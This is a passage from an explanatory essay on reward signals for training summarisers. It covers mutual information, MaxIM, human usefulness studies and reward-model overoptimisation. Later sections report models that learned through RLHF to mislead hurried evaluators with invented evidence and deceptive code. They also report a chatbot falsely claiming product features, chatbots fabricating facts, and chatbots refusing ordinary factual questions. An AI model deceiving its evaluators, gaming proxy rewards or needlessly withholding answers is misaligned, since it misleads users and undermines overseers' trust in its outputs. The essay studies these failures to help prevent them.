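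The main attraction of this approach is that one summariser can serve many agents. Zhang and colleagues tried SumOne, without further training, with four other agent models on both tests. Its summaries beat the agents' own in all eight comparisons, but fell short of the full record in six, by up to 0.08. These results are better evidence that SumOne transfers to new agents than to new tasks, because its training records also came from search and coding. Training brought the smallest gain on LongMemEval-S, the only test of a different kind.

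### Mutual information

Zhang and colleagues describe reconstruction quality as a substitute for a quantity from information theory, mutual information. Its definition starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about something, which one can measure in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely. If $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the source text before reading the summary, and $H(T \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, their mutual information is

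$$I(T;S) = H(T) - H(T \mid S).$$

Suppose a pump is faulty on one of eight equally likely wards, so the ward's name has an entropy of three bits. A summary that names the ward carries all three bits, while one that narrows the choice to two wards carries two bits, because one bit of uncertainty remains.

Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, argue that mutual information is a good measure of a summariser when nobody knows the later task. They define a task as any question with a fixed set of possible answers that the source settles, such as which topic a text belongs to. The error rate $P_e$ is how often an ideal reader, who makes the best possible guess from the summary, gets a different answer from the one in the source. They prove that for every such task

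$$D(I(T;S)) \;\le\; P_e \;\le\; 1 - 2^{-H(T \mid S)}.$$

($D$ is a function that depends on the task and never rises as information increases. The paper writes the upper bound as $1 - \kappa\, e^{I(T;S)}$, with a constant $\kappa$ that depends only on the sources.)

The upper bound holds because the source determines the answer, so the reader can't be more uncertain about the answer than about the source. If the reader's remaining uncertainty about the answer is $h$ bits, the most probable answer is right at least $2^{-h}$ of the time. A summary that leaves little uncertainty about the source therefore guarantees few errors on any task.

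The lower bound holds because the reader's guess depends on the source only through the summary, so the guess can't carry more information about the answer than the summary carries about the source. Reaching any given error rate takes a minimum amount of information. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, an 11% error rate takes half a bit, so a reader given a summary with half a bit of information will be wrong at least 11% of the time.

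Both bounds fall or stay the same as mutual information grows. Darrin and colleagues conclude that mutual information can measure quality for all tasks at once, though they acknowledge that the bounds may be loose.

### Eight facts and one question

An invented example shows how loosely rewards for retained information can track task performance. A source consists of eight independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, so its entropy is eight bits. The task is to report the eighth fact. One summary gives the other seven facts, and another gives only the eighth.

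| Summary | Information | Error rate within the bounds | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven other facts | 7 bits | 0 to 50% | 50% |
| The eighth fact | 1 bit | 0 to 99% | 0% |

The first summary leaves one bit of uncertainty, so its upper bound is $1 - 2^{-1}$, or 50%. The second leaves seven bits, so its upper bound is $1 - 2^{-7}$, or 99%. The lower bound is zero for both, since one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. These bounds are correct, but the first summary leaves the reader guessing despite having seven times as much information, while the second gives a perfect answer. Because the two ranges overlap, the bounds can't be used to rank the summaries on this task.

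More information does help on average if the later task is equally likely to depend on any of the eight facts. The seven-fact summary then has an error rate of about 6%, and the one-fact summary 44%. If the task depends on the eighth fact with probability $p$, and otherwise on one of the other seven, the error rate is $p/2$ for the seven-fact summary and $(1-p)/2$ for the one-fact summary. The one-fact summary is therefore better only if the task depends on the eighth fact more than half the time. A developer who knows nothing about the task should prefer the seven-fact summary, but may not if they know what most readers will ask.

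A length limit makes the problem more common. If a summary has room for only four facts, every choice of four carries four bits, so a reward based on mutual information scores them all equally.

Real facts also differ in how many bits they carry, and bits measure how hard a fact is to guess, not how much it matters. A random ten-digit serial number carries about 33 bits, while whether a pump is safe to use carries at most one. A reward based only on information would therefore score a summary higher for including the serial number than for saying whether the pump is safe.

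### How well it predicted task results

COSMIC estimates mutual information for a summariser from many sources and their summaries. Darrin and colleagues tested it on summarisers of English news by running the same classifier on each source and its summary, and checking whether the label stayed the same. The four classifiers identified sentiment, emotion, policy area and whether ChatGPT had written the text. In a fifth test, they measured how similar the embeddings of source and summary were. The table gives correlations between each measure and these results:

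| Measure | Sentiment | Emotion | Policy area | ChatGPT detection | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| BLANC | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens in the two texts, ROUGE-L counts shared word sequences, and BLANC measures how much a summary helps a model fill in hidden words. Mutual information predicted task results moderately well, but BERTScore did better on all four classification tasks, though sometimes only slightly. Mutual information did much better only on embedding similarity, where it may have had an advantage because COSMIC also works on embeddings.

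These tasks also depend mostly on the gist of a text. A summary can keep an article's sentiment while losing every name and number, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that need a particular detail.

The correlations are even weaker support for using mutual information as a reward, because they compare whole summarisers, not different summaries of the same source. When Darrin and colleagues scored each pair of source and summary, they found no useful correlation with the task results. They suggest no remedy but note that earlier work had more success when the language model that wrote the text also supplied the probabilities.

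*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a small model condenses a text for a larger one. It uses a language model's probabilities to estimate the mutual information between the text and its summary. On web pages, higher mutual information went with lower perplexity, meaning better predictions (correlation −0.84). But the correlation was across Llama models of different sizes, and a larger model may write more informative summaries and also be better in other ways. In the question-answering tests, the summariser was given the question first, so those results aren't evidence about tasks that are unknown when the summary is written.

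### Ideal readers and rough estimates

COSMIC's upper bound assumes an ideal reader who knows exactly how the summariser writes and can undo any change it makes to the facts. Suppose a summariser reverses every yes and no in the eight-fact source. Its summaries still carry all eight bits, because a reader who knows about the reversal can recover every fact, but an ordinary reader would get every fact wrong. An encrypted copy of the source would also carry full information for a reader with the key. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can score highly and still be unintelligible to people.

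A reconstruction reward largely avoids this problem because it gives credit only for what an actual model can recover. The frozen reconstructor would interpret the reversed facts literally and rebuild the wrong text. The result still depends on the reconstructor, and shorthand is still a problem for human readers.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate. An exact calculation would need the probability of every possible source and summary. COSMIC instead turns the texts into embeddings, fits a mixture of four Gaussian distributions to them, and calculates mutual information from the fit. The estimate may miss any information that the embeddings lose. The estimates also can't be used in the bounds, because many of the estimated values of $H(T \mid S)$ are negative. Negative values are normal for continuous quantities like embeddings, but they would make the upper bound on the error rate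 negative.

He and colleagues compare how probable a summary $s$ is given its own source $t$ with how probable it is on average across $N$ sources:

$$\hat{I} = \text{average of } \log \frac{p(s \mid t)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(s \mid t_j)}.$$

This estimate cannot exceed $\log N$. With $N = 20$ patients' records, the limit is 4.3 bits, just enough to identify which patient the summary is about. A summary that gave only an unusual name could reach that limit without mentioning the illness. In He and colleagues' tests on financial filings, the estimate levelled off with summarisers of only 3 billion parameters. Once it levels off, it barely differs between a good summary and a better one.

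### MaxIM: information rewards at every step

MaxIM, the method of Jeong and colleagues, compares two probabilities for each summary instead of fully estimating mutual information. It trains a summariser that reads a long text in pieces and rewrites its summary within a fixed length after each one. The summariser can't look back at earlier pieces to recover a detail it dropped, and the task reward arrives only at the end, so MaxIM adds two information rewards at every step.

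The first, called predictive sufficiency, depends on how much the summary helps a frozen critic model to predict a target. If the target $Y$ has $|Y|$ tokens and $q$ is the critic's probability, the score is

$$r_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\bigl[\log q(Y \mid \text{summary}) - \log q(Y \mid \text{no summary})\bigr].$$

If the critic gives each token of the target a probability of 0.6 with the summary and 0.2 without it, the score is $\log 3$, or 1.10. This reward still depends on a task, because when the summariser reads scientific papers, the targets are the answers to the test questions about each paper.

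The second reward, recursive consistency, needs no questions. The critic calculates how much more probable the new summary becomes once it has read the previous summary and the latest piece of text:

$$r_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{|z|}\bigl[\log q(z \mid \text{previous summary, new text}) - \log q(z \mid \text{neither})\bigr],$$

where $z$ is the new summary. If the new text mentions 12 withdrawn pumps, the token "12" might have a probability of 0.5 with the text and 0.005 without it, which contributes $\log 100$, or 4.6. An invented detail is about as improbable either way, so it contributes roughly zero and lowers the average. Jeong and colleagues chose this direction deliberately. A score for predicting the source from the summary may not fall when a summary adds false claims to true ones. SumOne's reward works in that other direction, so its precision score catches a false claim only if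 the claim misleads the reconstructor about a hidden block.

MaxIM limits the size of both scores, gives sufficiency nearly three times the weight of consistency, and adds them to the task reward. Each update to the summary also gets credit for rewards at later steps. On the scientific papers, the information rewards stay at full strength for the first 450 of the 1,000 training steps and fade to zero by step 600, leaving only the task reward.

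The summariser read each paper in 500-token pieces and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens. A frozen model then answered five multiple-choice questions from the final summary, with a penalty for wrong answers and the option of declining. The table gives the resulting score out of 100 and the average number of claims in the summary that the paper supported:

| Training reward | Supported claims | Question score |
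|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Task only | 47.3 | 54.4 |
| Both information rewards, no task | 63.4 | 50.3 |
| Task and sufficiency | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| Task and both information rewards | 54.0 | 66.4 |

The summariser trained only on information kept the most supported claims but answered worse than the one trained only on the task, even though one of the two information rewards used the test questions. This result is a real counterpart to the eight-fact example. Jeong and colleagues did not test the consistency reward alone, which would be the truly task-free version, and nothing in that reward would favour the claims needed to answer the questions.

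Training on information alone also led, eventually, to telegraphic text. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the consistency score, which rises when a summary's wording is improbable without the source, as odd shorthand is.

The combination scored 12 points higher than the task reward alone. The lead grew to 16 points on questions about early sections of a paper, which the summariser had to remember through many later updates. The information rewards were most useful early in training, while the summariser was still learning what to keep. When they stayed at full strength until the end of training, the score was only 57.1.

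Rewarding each update for its immediate information, without regard to later steps, did not help. Jeong and colleagues generated eight candidate updates at each step, picked the one with the highest information reward, and trained a summariser to imitate these choices. The trained summariser scored 29.1, slightly below the untrained model. They argue that a summariser trained this way can fill its limited space with details from the first pieces and leave no room for later ones.

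In a second experiment, the summariser kept a running description of a user's goals and preferences for a chat assistant. The task reward was the accuracy of the final description. Training on that reward alone lowered satisfaction, rated by GPT-4.1 on a 10-point scale, by 0.30 points compared with no description. Training on the information reward alone made no difference, and training on both raised satisfaction by 0.05 points, too little to distinguish from zero. So a task reward doesn't always beat an information reward, as here, where it measured the final description but the assistant had to rely on all the earlier ones.

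### When to leave the task out

A task-free reward is reasonable when the summary will have many varied uses and no small set of facts matters to most of them. It also works better when the summary has room for most of the source's content, because fewer decisions about what to leave out then depend on the reward. The eventual reader should also be a model similar to the one that computes the reward. The memory of a general-purpose agent comes close to meeting these conditions, and SumOne's results are consistent with that.

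A hospital memo for ward staff meets none of these conditions. The staff need a few facts far more than the rest, they have little time to read, and the developer can write down the important questions in advance. A reward without a task would not use that knowledge.

In many cases, the developer has only some idea of what readers will need. One option is to change what SumOne hides. Hiding user instructions and error messages more often than routine output, for example, would reward the summariser more for keeping them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Another option, with better evidence at least for scientific papers, is MaxIM's schedule, which uses information rewards while the summariser is learning to retain details, then uses task performance to determine which ones to keep.

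## Whether summaries that score well help people

A formula or a model computes most of the rewards described so far, and most of the scores used to test the trained summarisers. If the summaries are meant for people, the better test is how well people do a task with them. Few experiments measure this, and fewer still compare the results with quality scores for the same summaries.

### Three tasks, ten versions of each text

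The main comparison of this kind is by Pu, Gao and Wan, who had ten graduate students do each task. Every news article came in ten versions: the full text, a human-written summary, and summaries by eight automatic systems. The summaries were of similar length. No student saw two versions of the same article, and each saw the same number of texts from every system.

One task was to answer four questions about an article. Pu's team wrote one set of questions from the full articles and another from the human-written summaries. The other tasks were to choose topic tags from a list of 11 and to rate the similarity of two articles from 1 to 4. The averages for "all summaries" include the human-written ones:

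| Task | Source | Human summary | All summaries | Time: source → all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the article (exact answers) | 51% | 27% | 24% | 212 → 88 seconds |
| Questions from the human summary (exact answers) | 32% | 54% | 22% | 280 → 106 seconds |
| Tagging (correct decisions) | 88% | 91% | 89% | 73 → 30 seconds |
| Similarity (squared error, lower is better) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 38 → 22 seconds |

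Students spent about 60% less time on questions when they used summaries, but they also got half as many correct answers on questions drawn from the article. They needed about 105 seconds per correct answer with the full article and 92 with a summary, so the saving per correct answer was small. In tagging, summaries cut the time by more than half with no loss of accuracy. Pu's team suggests that an overall judgement needs less information than a specific question, and that the extra detail in a full article can mislead. Students tended to give longer texts more tags.

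The human summaries scored 54% on questions written from them, but 27% on questions written from the article. One automatic system, BRIO, scored 31% on the questions written from the article. The people who wrote the summaries and the people who wrote the questions had often picked different facts, so the choice of questions can decide which summary looks more useful.

### Which scores predicted usefulness

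Pu's team also computed 14 automatic quality scores. Across the eight systems, ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with how well people answered questions, but only 0.40 to 0.56 with the tagging and similarity results. SummaQA, a question-based score developed by Scialom and colleagues, requires a reader model, but its correlations with the question-answering results were no higher than ROUGE-1's, at 0.85 to 0.93.

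The systems that helped most with questions were not the ones that helped most with tagging, and the correlation between the two was between −0.2 and 0.2. GPT-3 had the best tagging score of the eight systems but was among the worst for questions, because it tended to paraphrase an article in general terms and omit details. A reward based on one of these downstream tasks could easily favour summaries that are worse for the other.

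The tagging results are less certain than they look, however. Each system's score rests on 1,100 yes-or-no decisions (100 articles and 11 tags), so chance alone would typically shift it by about 0.9 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the eight scores is only 1.0 point. The systems may have been almost equally useful for tagging, in which case no quality score could have predicted their order. Question-answering scores varied much more, from 15% to 31% on questions from the article. With only eight systems, a correlation of 0.56 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about −0.2 to 0.9. The data are good evidence that word overlap tracked usefulness for answering questions, but weak evidence that it fails to do so for tagging.

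A bigger limitation, as with COSMIC, is that these correlations compare whole systems, and correlations over single summaries were much lower. The systems are also old, and the students were reading in their second language.

*Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin et al., 2025) found that AI-generated passage summaries helped people with low comprehension scores and hurt people with high ones. An average over all readers could hide both effects.

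### Doctors with and without summaries

More recent studies have given clinicians summaries written by language models. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of several heart-failure patients. For half of the patients, the physicians had a summary as well as the full record, and they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions about those patients.

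The summaries made no clear difference to accuracy or speed. Accuracy was 86.7% with a summary and 88.1% without, and average time was 9.5 minutes with a summary and 10.3 without (p = 0.46). Yet seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, and all eight said they were likely to use them. These summaries would have scored very well if the reward had been the physicians' opinion.

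But the study was too small to show that they were wrong. With about 30 questionnaires in each condition, the data were consistent with anything from the summaries saving nearly three minutes to their adding about one. Practice made more difference than the summaries, as physicians took 12.5 minutes over their first patient and 8.6 over their last. Physicians who relied more often on the summaries finished faster, but they chose when to use them, and may have chosen the cases where the answer was easy to find.

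A larger study in ordinary clinics, *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, found a small drop in the time clinicians spent reviewing records. The 17 clinicians averaged 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit before they had the tool and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards, over about 8,000 visits in each period. The study had no comparison group. It measured only time and opinions, so it can't show whether the clinicians missed anything.

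Clinicians can also prefer one kind of summary to another when both give similar task results. *DistillNote* (2025) compared three ways of summarising clinical notes. Clinicians preferred the summaries written in one step to the most condensed ones in 9 of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for usefulness in deciding what to do. But when a model predicted heart failure from the summaries, all three kinds came within 4% of the full notes on a standard measure of accuracy. A reward based on that prediction would have differed little between the summaries, despite the clinicians' preference.

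*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reports that standard metrics alone did not capture what the specialists preferred. The specialists favoured summaries written by people, even though they couldn't reliably tell which ones those were. However, nobody tested whether the favoured summaries led to better decisions.

### Judging a book summary without reading the book

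All these studies used sources that a person can read in minutes, or at least search. For a novel, even collecting opinions is expensive. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that a paid rater took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so they trained a version of GPT-3 on judgements of small parts of the task.

A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This repeats until one summary is left, usually after three such rounds. At each level, raters compare two summaries against the text the model was given, either a passage or a group of earlier summaries. Comparing two summaries of a passage takes about two minutes. The comparisons train a reward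 model, and each summary is rewarded only for its own quality, regardless of how the later summaries made from it turn out.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but the average rating was well below that of the human summaries. Reward training clearly beat imitation in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

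Ratings for whole books were lower than for any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes accumulate. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he wanted to marry her. A rater judging a summary of that summary doesn't see the passage, so repeating the proposal looks accurate. Raters can also miss a theme that builds up through details too small to appear in any passage summary.

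Wu and colleagues would have preferred to have raters judge summaries against the original text, using the lower summaries as an aid. But the models of the time couldn't take in enough text, and this approach would have made the raters' work harder.

In a downstream test, a frozen reader model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about books and film scripts from the summaries alone. Its answers scored 21.6 for word overlap with the correct ones, compared with 32.0 for the best earlier system, which searched the full text, and 23.3 for the next best. This is a good result for a summariser that wasn't trained for question answering. But the questions were written from Wikipedia plot summaries, so they were about the kind of event that summaries usually include. The reader also scored higher with the summaries one level below the top (21.0) than with the single final summary (18.5),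 so the last round of summarising removed some of the answers.

### When people approve more wrong answers

The raters in the book project could at least compare each summary with a short text. Readers often can't check a summary at all, or don't have time to. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the general point that people can tell an answer that is sourced from one that merely looks sourced only by checking the citations, which takes a lot of work.

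In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on a reward that imitates hurried human approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

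For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The share of wrong answers accepted covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

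| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the inventions were more convincing and the arguments more consistent. Incorrect programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

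Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup caused much of the effect. In the question task, the reward model never received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, which didn't contain enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. It usually couldn't find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it, so it could raise its reward only by sounding convincing.

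Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from giving the models the story. Accuracy in this last test still did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests the original result was fragile.

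They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but doubted that this explained most of the effect there.

In the LessWrong version of *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans"*, Wen's team replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

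The reply is partly convincing for summaries. A patient who rates a summary of her hospital stay has usually not read the record, so a reward model trained on such ratings would also lack the source. But a summariser has the source, unlike the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so it could learn to be accurate if the reward favoured accuracy. The human results still show that people with three minutes and the full passage often accept a persuasive wrong answer, though not how often ordinary training produces such answers. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the scorer the source, even when the reader won't have it.

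### Asking people after the outcome

Another option is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot has a table of products and their features, which the shopper can learn about only from the chatbot. The shopper is in a similar position to someone who reads a summary without the source.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned whether the chosen product met the shopper's needs. During training, a language model simulated the shoppers, raters and outcomes. They then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

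| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Share of buyers with regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

One chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked, but the ratings people gave before learning the outcome did not show that it was much worse. Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence, while the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The simulation can therefore contain errors without rewarding the chatbot for exploiting them.

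Shopping is a convenient case because the outcome is immediate and a program can calculate it. A patient, by contrast, may learn only months later, or never, that a summary left out an important warning.

### Human accuracy as a reward

A comprehension test gives a quicker outcome. The reward would be the number of questions that people answer correctly from the summary, perhaps with a deduction for the time they take:

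$$R = \text{correct answers} - \frac{t}{c},$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds and $c$ is the number of seconds that one more correct answer is worth. In Pu's data, the source gave about 2.0 correct answers in 212 seconds and a summary about 1.0 in 88 seconds. The two are equal at a $c$ of about 117. If a correct answer is worth more than two minutes of the reader's time, as it surely is on a hospital ward, those readers were better off with the source. The deduction would also penalise clipped text that a model reads easily and a person doesn't.

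Unlike approval, a reward based on downstream task performance falls when a persuasive error misleads the reader. But it requires an answer key, so someone has to read the source carefully. This only has to be done once per source, since the same key can be used to score every summary in a GRPO group.

Testing readers takes more time. Nobody can fairly take the same test twice, so a group of eight summaries needs eight people. At 88 seconds each, a group takes about 12 minutes and 1,000 groups take about 200 hours, not much more than the 150 hours of human work in Wen and colleagues' study. Clinical texts take longer. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), physicians needed about 10 minutes to read a patient's notes and rate one summary. At that rate, 1,000 groups of eight would take physicians over 1,300 hours.

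One reader per summary also gives a very noisy reward. Suppose readers answer 80% of questions correctly from one summary and 70% from another. If one person answers four questions from each, the better summary scores higher 47% of the time, lower 22% of the time, and the same otherwise. A developer would need about 37 readers per summary for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Training can average over many noisy groups, but differences between readers add more noise, and the developer would have to correct for each person's usual score.

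Delay is probably the hardest problem. GRPO needs new scores after every update. If collecting readers' answers took a day at each of the 80 steps in Cao and Xie's training run, the run would take nearly three months instead of a few hours. A developer could instead collect the answers once and use them to build DPO pairs or to train a reward model that predicts readers' accuracy. The reward model would be much faster, but it would be another proxy for how well summaries help readers.

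Simulated readers, like those of Soós and colleagues, also avoid the delay, but matching people's verdicts is not enough by itself. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the two simple tests agreed with the evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63), yet training on those tests still produced programs that fooled people. A simulated reader that answers questions with known answers is safer than one that gives a verdict, because a false summary then usually lowers the reward.

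People can still check the finished summariser, which takes far less of their time than scoring every training step. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, by the same standard as above, would take 74 people, each answering four questions about a different article. Half would read the old summariser's output and half the new one's. At the speed of Pu's students, they would spend less than two hours reading in total.

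## When a correlated signal can replace the direct measure

Human readers are too slow to score summaries at every training step, so even a developer who cares only about readers' judgments has to train on a proxy. The usual argument for a proxy is that it correlates with the direct measure, but that correlation may not hold once training changes the summaries.

### Word overlap and human ratings

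ROUGE, for many years the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{sequences of } N \text{ words in the reference that also occur in the summary}}{\text{all sequences of } N \text{ words in the reference}}.$$

Many papers combine this share with the share of the summary's word sequences that also appear in the reference. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

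Suppose the reference for the hospital memo is summary B, the correct full sentence. Summary C, which names the wrong ward, contains 20 of the reference's 21 words, for a ROUGE-1 of 95%. Summary D, the correct list, contains 12 of them, or 57%. C also contains 90% of the reference's pairs of adjacent words, while D contains 20%.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with crowdworkers' ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings, and 39% of the summaries that were good by ROUGE-1 were also good by the raters' standard. ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly well, which partly explains why it has been used for so long, but this is little help in training.

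Böhm and colleagues then trained a small reward model on the ratings. The model needed only the article and the summary as input, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings. They trained the same summariser once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward, and three people rated the results for 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average was 1.75 with ROUGE and 2.20 with the learned reward, even though the second summariser had lower ROUGE scores. Six of the ROUGE-trained summaries contained repetition, compared with two of the others. The test was small, but the difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). So a correlation of about 0.5 was enough to improve the summaries, at least with this amount of training.

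### Sixty-five thousand comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues took the idea much further. They used posts from TL;DR, the Reddit collection described earlier, that had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and hired raters to choose the better of two summaries of a post. The researchers trained the raters closely because raters in an earlier project had favoured summaries that the researchers thought were poor. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

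The team collected comparisons in rounds. In each round, it sampled summaries from its current models, sent batches of pairs to the raters, retrained the reward model on all the choices so far, and used it to train new summarisers. The final dataset had almost 65,000 comparisons.

Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the reward, the figure was about 70%, or about 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries. That model improved most on covering the important points, and 45% of its summaries got full marks for overall quality, compared with 23% of the references. This took thousands of hours of raters' time, and reward training for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

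Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising more strongly against a reward model. They used an earlier version of their reward model to train a series of summarisers with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had raters compare each one's summaries with the references. The summaries improved at first but got worse with further optimisation, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

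The most heavily optimised summariser had a KL divergence of 250 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) from its starting point, compared with 14 to 18 for the final models. Its summaries still conveyed the gist, but it used almost the same template for every post. One summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", and most ended in a plea such as "pls halp".

In tests, the larger of the final reward models scored a correct summary above a version with the people's roles reversed 97% of the time, a difference that a measure of word overlap would mostly miss. But when the team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that weren't asking for advice, the smaller model preferred the altered summaries about two-thirds of the time. The template's pleas for help may come from a similar flaw in the earlier version of the reward model.

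For comparison, the team optimised ROUGE by a simpler method, best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. With ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. ROUGE was also less useful on better summaries. The table shows how often each measure agreed with a rater's choice between two summaries by the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, where chance would give 50%:

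| Measure | Imitation-trained model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model (6.7B) | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The decline is partly due to harder choices, since people also agreed with each other less. But the reward model stayed well above chance, while ROUGE fell to chance and did worse than choosing the longer summary. A developer who had validated ROUGE on the older model would have had no warning of this.

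### Measurements since then

Later studies often use a strong reward model as a stand-in for human ratings. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged two such models and trained chatbots of 1 to 2 billion parameters on weaker proxies. They measured the share of the proxy's gain that had no counterpart in quality:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}.$$

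After 600 steps the share was between 41% and 66%. In one run it rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% at the end. Quality levelled off but didn't collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

Their most useful result for choosing a proxy is that the accuracy of two reward models did not indicate how chatbots trained on them would fail. Both models were 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and chatbots trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and chatbots trained on it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

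Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the formula

$$\text{quality} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

fitted the results well, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and data. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

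More comparisons help, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled each response's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the proxy comes from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed $K$, they prove that

$$\text{gain in quality} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

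where $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 justifies about 2.3 more nats of divergence and, with $p = 1$, raises the ceiling from 4.5 standard deviations to 4.9. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard, this kind of curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

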